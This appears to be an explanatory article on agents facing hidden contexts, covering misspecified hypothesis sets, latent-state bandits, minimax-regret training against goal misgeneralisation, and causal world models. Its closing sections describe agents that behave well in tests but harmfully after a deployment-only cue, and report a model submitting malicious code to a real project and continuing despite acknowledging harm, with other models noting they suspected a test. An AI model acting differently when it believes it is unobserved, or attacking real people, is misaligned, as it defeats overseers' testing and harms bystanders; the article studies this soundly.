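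Which one it settles on depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a candidate predicts. If the true probabilities of the results are p(x) and a candidate gives them probabilities q(x), the divergence is

D(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence D(p, qⱼ) is zero if candidate j is exactly right. Each observation changes the log odds of candidate j over candidate k by D(p, qₖ) − D(p, qⱼ) on average. So over many observations of the same kind, the odds in favour of the candidate with the smaller divergence grow exponentially, even if that candidate is also wrong.

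Suppose an agent knows only the two usual environments for the 0.75/0.25 levers, but the left lever really wins with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.9. For pulls of the left lever, the divergence is 0.054 for environment 1 and 0.274 for environment 2. After 100 left pulls with 60 wins, the odds for environment 1 are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent is practically certain that the right lever wins a quarter of the time, so it has no reason to try that lever.

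Environment 2 has the smaller divergence for pulls of the right lever, so early luck decides which lever the agent settles on. If the agent always pulls the lever that most results favour and breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on the left lever in about 17% of episodes of unlimited length, and then loses 0.3 per pull.

Even when two candidates predict equally badly, the agent rarely stays undecided. If both levers really pay half the time, the lead in evidence is a random walk with no preferred direction. After 100 pulls, a lead of ten for either candidate is common, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in that candidate's favor.

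The agent can't use its belief to detect that something is missing from the set, because the belief only compares the candidates with each other. It has to check separately whether the most probable candidate predicts well. If environment 1 is correct, the agent should expect 75 wins in 100 left pulls, and 60 or fewer would happen less than once in a thousand such runs. A result that low is good evidence that something is missing, though it doesn't identify what.

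### A context that changes during the episode

An agent that assumes a fixed context gives old evidence full weight even after the context changes. Suppose it has made 50 pulls in environment 1 of the 0.75/0.25 levers when the context switches. On average, results favoring environment 1 then outnumber those favoring environment 2 by 25, and each further left pull reduces that lead by 0.5. The agent therefore needs about 50 more pulls before it stops favoring environment 1, and during those pulls it wins about 25 fewer times than it would have with the better lever.

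An agent that knows the levers swap with probability 0.1 between pulls does much better. Its belief never exceeds 0.9 before a pull, so two losses in a row are always enough to make it change levers. But it is less certain when the levers haven't swapped.

Learning is also harder, because the agent may not know how often the state changes or what rewards each state gives. In *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits*, Jin, Hung and colleagues (2026) contrast latent MDPs with their own problem, in which the agent acts in one continuous run and the hidden state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a website visitor may go from browsing to being ready to buy.

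Without modeling these movements, their simplest algorithm uses the last action and its reward as a clue to the current state, and learns which action tends to be rewarded after each clue. This fails when a clue fits several states. In one of their examples, the first action gives an average reward of 0.4 in two states, but the second gives 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. Trying both actions gives a "fingerprint" that tells the states apart, as long as the state doesn't change between tries. More elaborate versions take a new fingerprint only when the old one seems out of date.

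In simulations, these methods had lower regret than standard bandit algorithms when the fingerprints were distinctive and recent. They did worse when rewards were noisy, fingerprints were similar, or the state changed during a test. The paper also splits regret into a part due to ambiguous clues and a part due to learning, similar to the split between the loss from a hidden context and learning regret.

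In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, Li and Stoltz (2026) prove regret bounds for a related problem in which the state may switch arbitrarily often. The agent also sees features in each round, such as economic indicators that differ between a crisis and a boom. Regret is measured against an agent that knows all the probabilities and pay-offs but has to infer the state from these features.

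Over T rounds, the regret is of order T^(7/8). In a simplified version, where rewards depend on the belief about the state instead of the state itself, it is of order T^(3/4). At both rates, the loss per round goes to zero, but slowly. Halving the bound on this loss takes 256 times as many rounds at the T^(7/8) rate and 16 times as many at the T^(3/4) rate, compared with 4 times for √T.

The full version is harder because past rewards are also evidence about the state, and the agent's choices determine which rewards it sees. Li and Stoltz limit this dependence by updating the reward estimates only at intervals. They also assume that the hidden state depends less and less on its earlier values as time passes. This is false for a fixed context, so their bounds don't include the latent MDP as a special case.

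For control problems, Feng and colleagues prove that four consecutive observations can be enough to recover the distribution of an evolving context, up to a relabelling. The theorem requires different contexts to have sufficiently different effects on what the agent sees. It concerns what a learner could work out with unlimited data, so four observations needn't identify the context with certainty. The last of the four comes after the moment whose context is being inferred, so an agent choosing its next action doesn't have it yet.

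### An average that hides a rare disaster

Even a correct list with correct weights can lead to a policy that nobody would want to deploy. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions:

| | Reward in environment 1 (weight 0.99) | Reward in environment 2 (weight 0.01) | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Action b | 0.9 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.1 |

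Regret here is how much less an action earns than the best action in the same environment. Action a is best on average but earns nothing in environment 2. Action b is best under minimax regret, which makes the largest regret as small as possible. An agent that can randomise does slightly better by choosing action a one time in eleven, which gives a regret of 1/11, about 0.091, in both environments.

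Minimax regret doesn't use the weights, so wrong weights can't affect it. It also differs from maximising the worst-case reward. If we add a third environment in which neither action gives any reward, the worst-case reward is zero whatever the agent does, so maximising it no longer helps the agent choose. The regret in the new environment is also zero, so the minimax-regret choice stays the same.

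### Training on the environments with the most regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. In the paper's example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that just goes to the corner earns almost the full reward.

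Suppose total reward is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. Always going to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this policy. The policy could then fail completely in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. By contrast, a policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible maximum regret loses at most 0.01 in every maze. That minimum is zero because an agent that sees the whole maze can act optimally in each one.

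In practice, an adversary searches for mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary favours mazes where doing so leads to high regret. As the mouse improves, its regret on those mazes falls and the adversary selects other mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods in three grid worlds. One method stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. The other also edits stored mazes to make similar ones. In the corner task, domain randomisation learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese outside the corner, while the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the editing method learned the right goal in all three worlds at every positive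 proportion they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

However, exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible reward. In practice, the method uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in a maze instead, which is too low if the agent has never done well there. In a task with keys and chests, this error made the editing method do worse than domain randomisation.

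The method also works only if the adversary has access to the revealing mazes and the reward in them is correct. If no training maze has the cheese away from the corner, and no edit can create one, the method can't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert.

A hidden context weakens the guarantee itself, because there may be no single policy that is optimal in every environment. In the table above, every policy has a regret of at least 1/11 in some environment, but with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the lowest possible average regret is only 0.01. Under the hidden-context version of the theorem, the agent can fall short of the hidden-context optimum by the difference between these two regrets, about 0.081. The randomised policy falls short by exactly that much, averaging 0.909 instead of 0.99.

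Training can stall for the same reason. An adversary that looks for high regret may keep choosing an environment where the regret is unavoidable, and the agent then has no incentive to improve in the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build on work by Beukman and colleagues to suggest a refinement that reduces regret in the other environments once the worst case can't improve.

### Does doing well everywhere require a causal model?

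An agent might learn how its surroundings work and adapt to whatever changes, rather than prepare for particular environments. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that in a certain class of tasks, any agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly.

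Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. Records from the old ward may show that a symptom and a disease occur together. To make good decisions in the new ward, the doctor also has to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease affects the symptom.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a patient will recover, and we want to know the probability q that a patient recovers after receiving a drug. We tell the agent that the patient receives the drug with probability p, and that otherwise recovery is impossible. The best guess is "recovery" when pq is above 0.5. If the agent changes its guess at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. By combining many such changes, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the whole causal model for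 almost all tasks in the class. If the agent's regret is small instead of zero, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak influences.

The agent in this theorem is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because an agent that does well without being told could do equally well when told, by ignoring the information. But in a latent MDP, it may be impossible to do well without being told. When the first pull disables the other lever, any uninformed agent loses at least half the available reward in one of the two environments. The theorem assumes low regret, so it can't be used to infer what such an agent has learned.

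The theorem also doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment, so it doesn't apply to MDPs, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. It requires the agent to make good decisions under changes to every relevant variable, a much larger set than a short list of environments. An agent that faces only the two usual lever environments can play optimally by counting results.

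An agent can use a causal model to pursue any goal that depends on the model's variables, so even a proof that the agent has learned the model would not show which goal it will pursue in a new situation.

### Testing an agent before deployment

Developers usually test AI agents in a range of settings and then deploy them in others. If an agent can tell an untested setting apart from the tested ones, its good average behaviour in the tests doesn't constrain what it does in the new setting.

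Suppose that deployment always begins with an observation that never occurs in a test. For any agent that behaves well in the tests, there is a second agent that acts identically except after this observation, when it does something harmful. The two agents produce the same test results however many tests the developers run. The second agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because training may never have shaped its behaviour after that observation.

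Tests are informative to the extent that the agent can't tell them from deployment. If a test and a deployment produce the same histories with the same probabilities, a policy behaves the same way in both. But suppose 95% of tests contain a clue that deployment never does, and the other 5% look just like deployment. An agent that misbehaves whenever the clue is absent will misbehave in 5% of tests and in every deployment. With 20 tests, there is a 36% chance that the developers see no misbehaviour.

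The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has met a practical version of this problem. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1%. But the newer models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

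Treating "test" and "deployment" as two hidden contexts is an interpretation, not part of the AISI analysis. It explains why a low attack rate is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test. But it doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's actions didn't simply follow from the belief it reported. In reconstructions of the incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run they observed.
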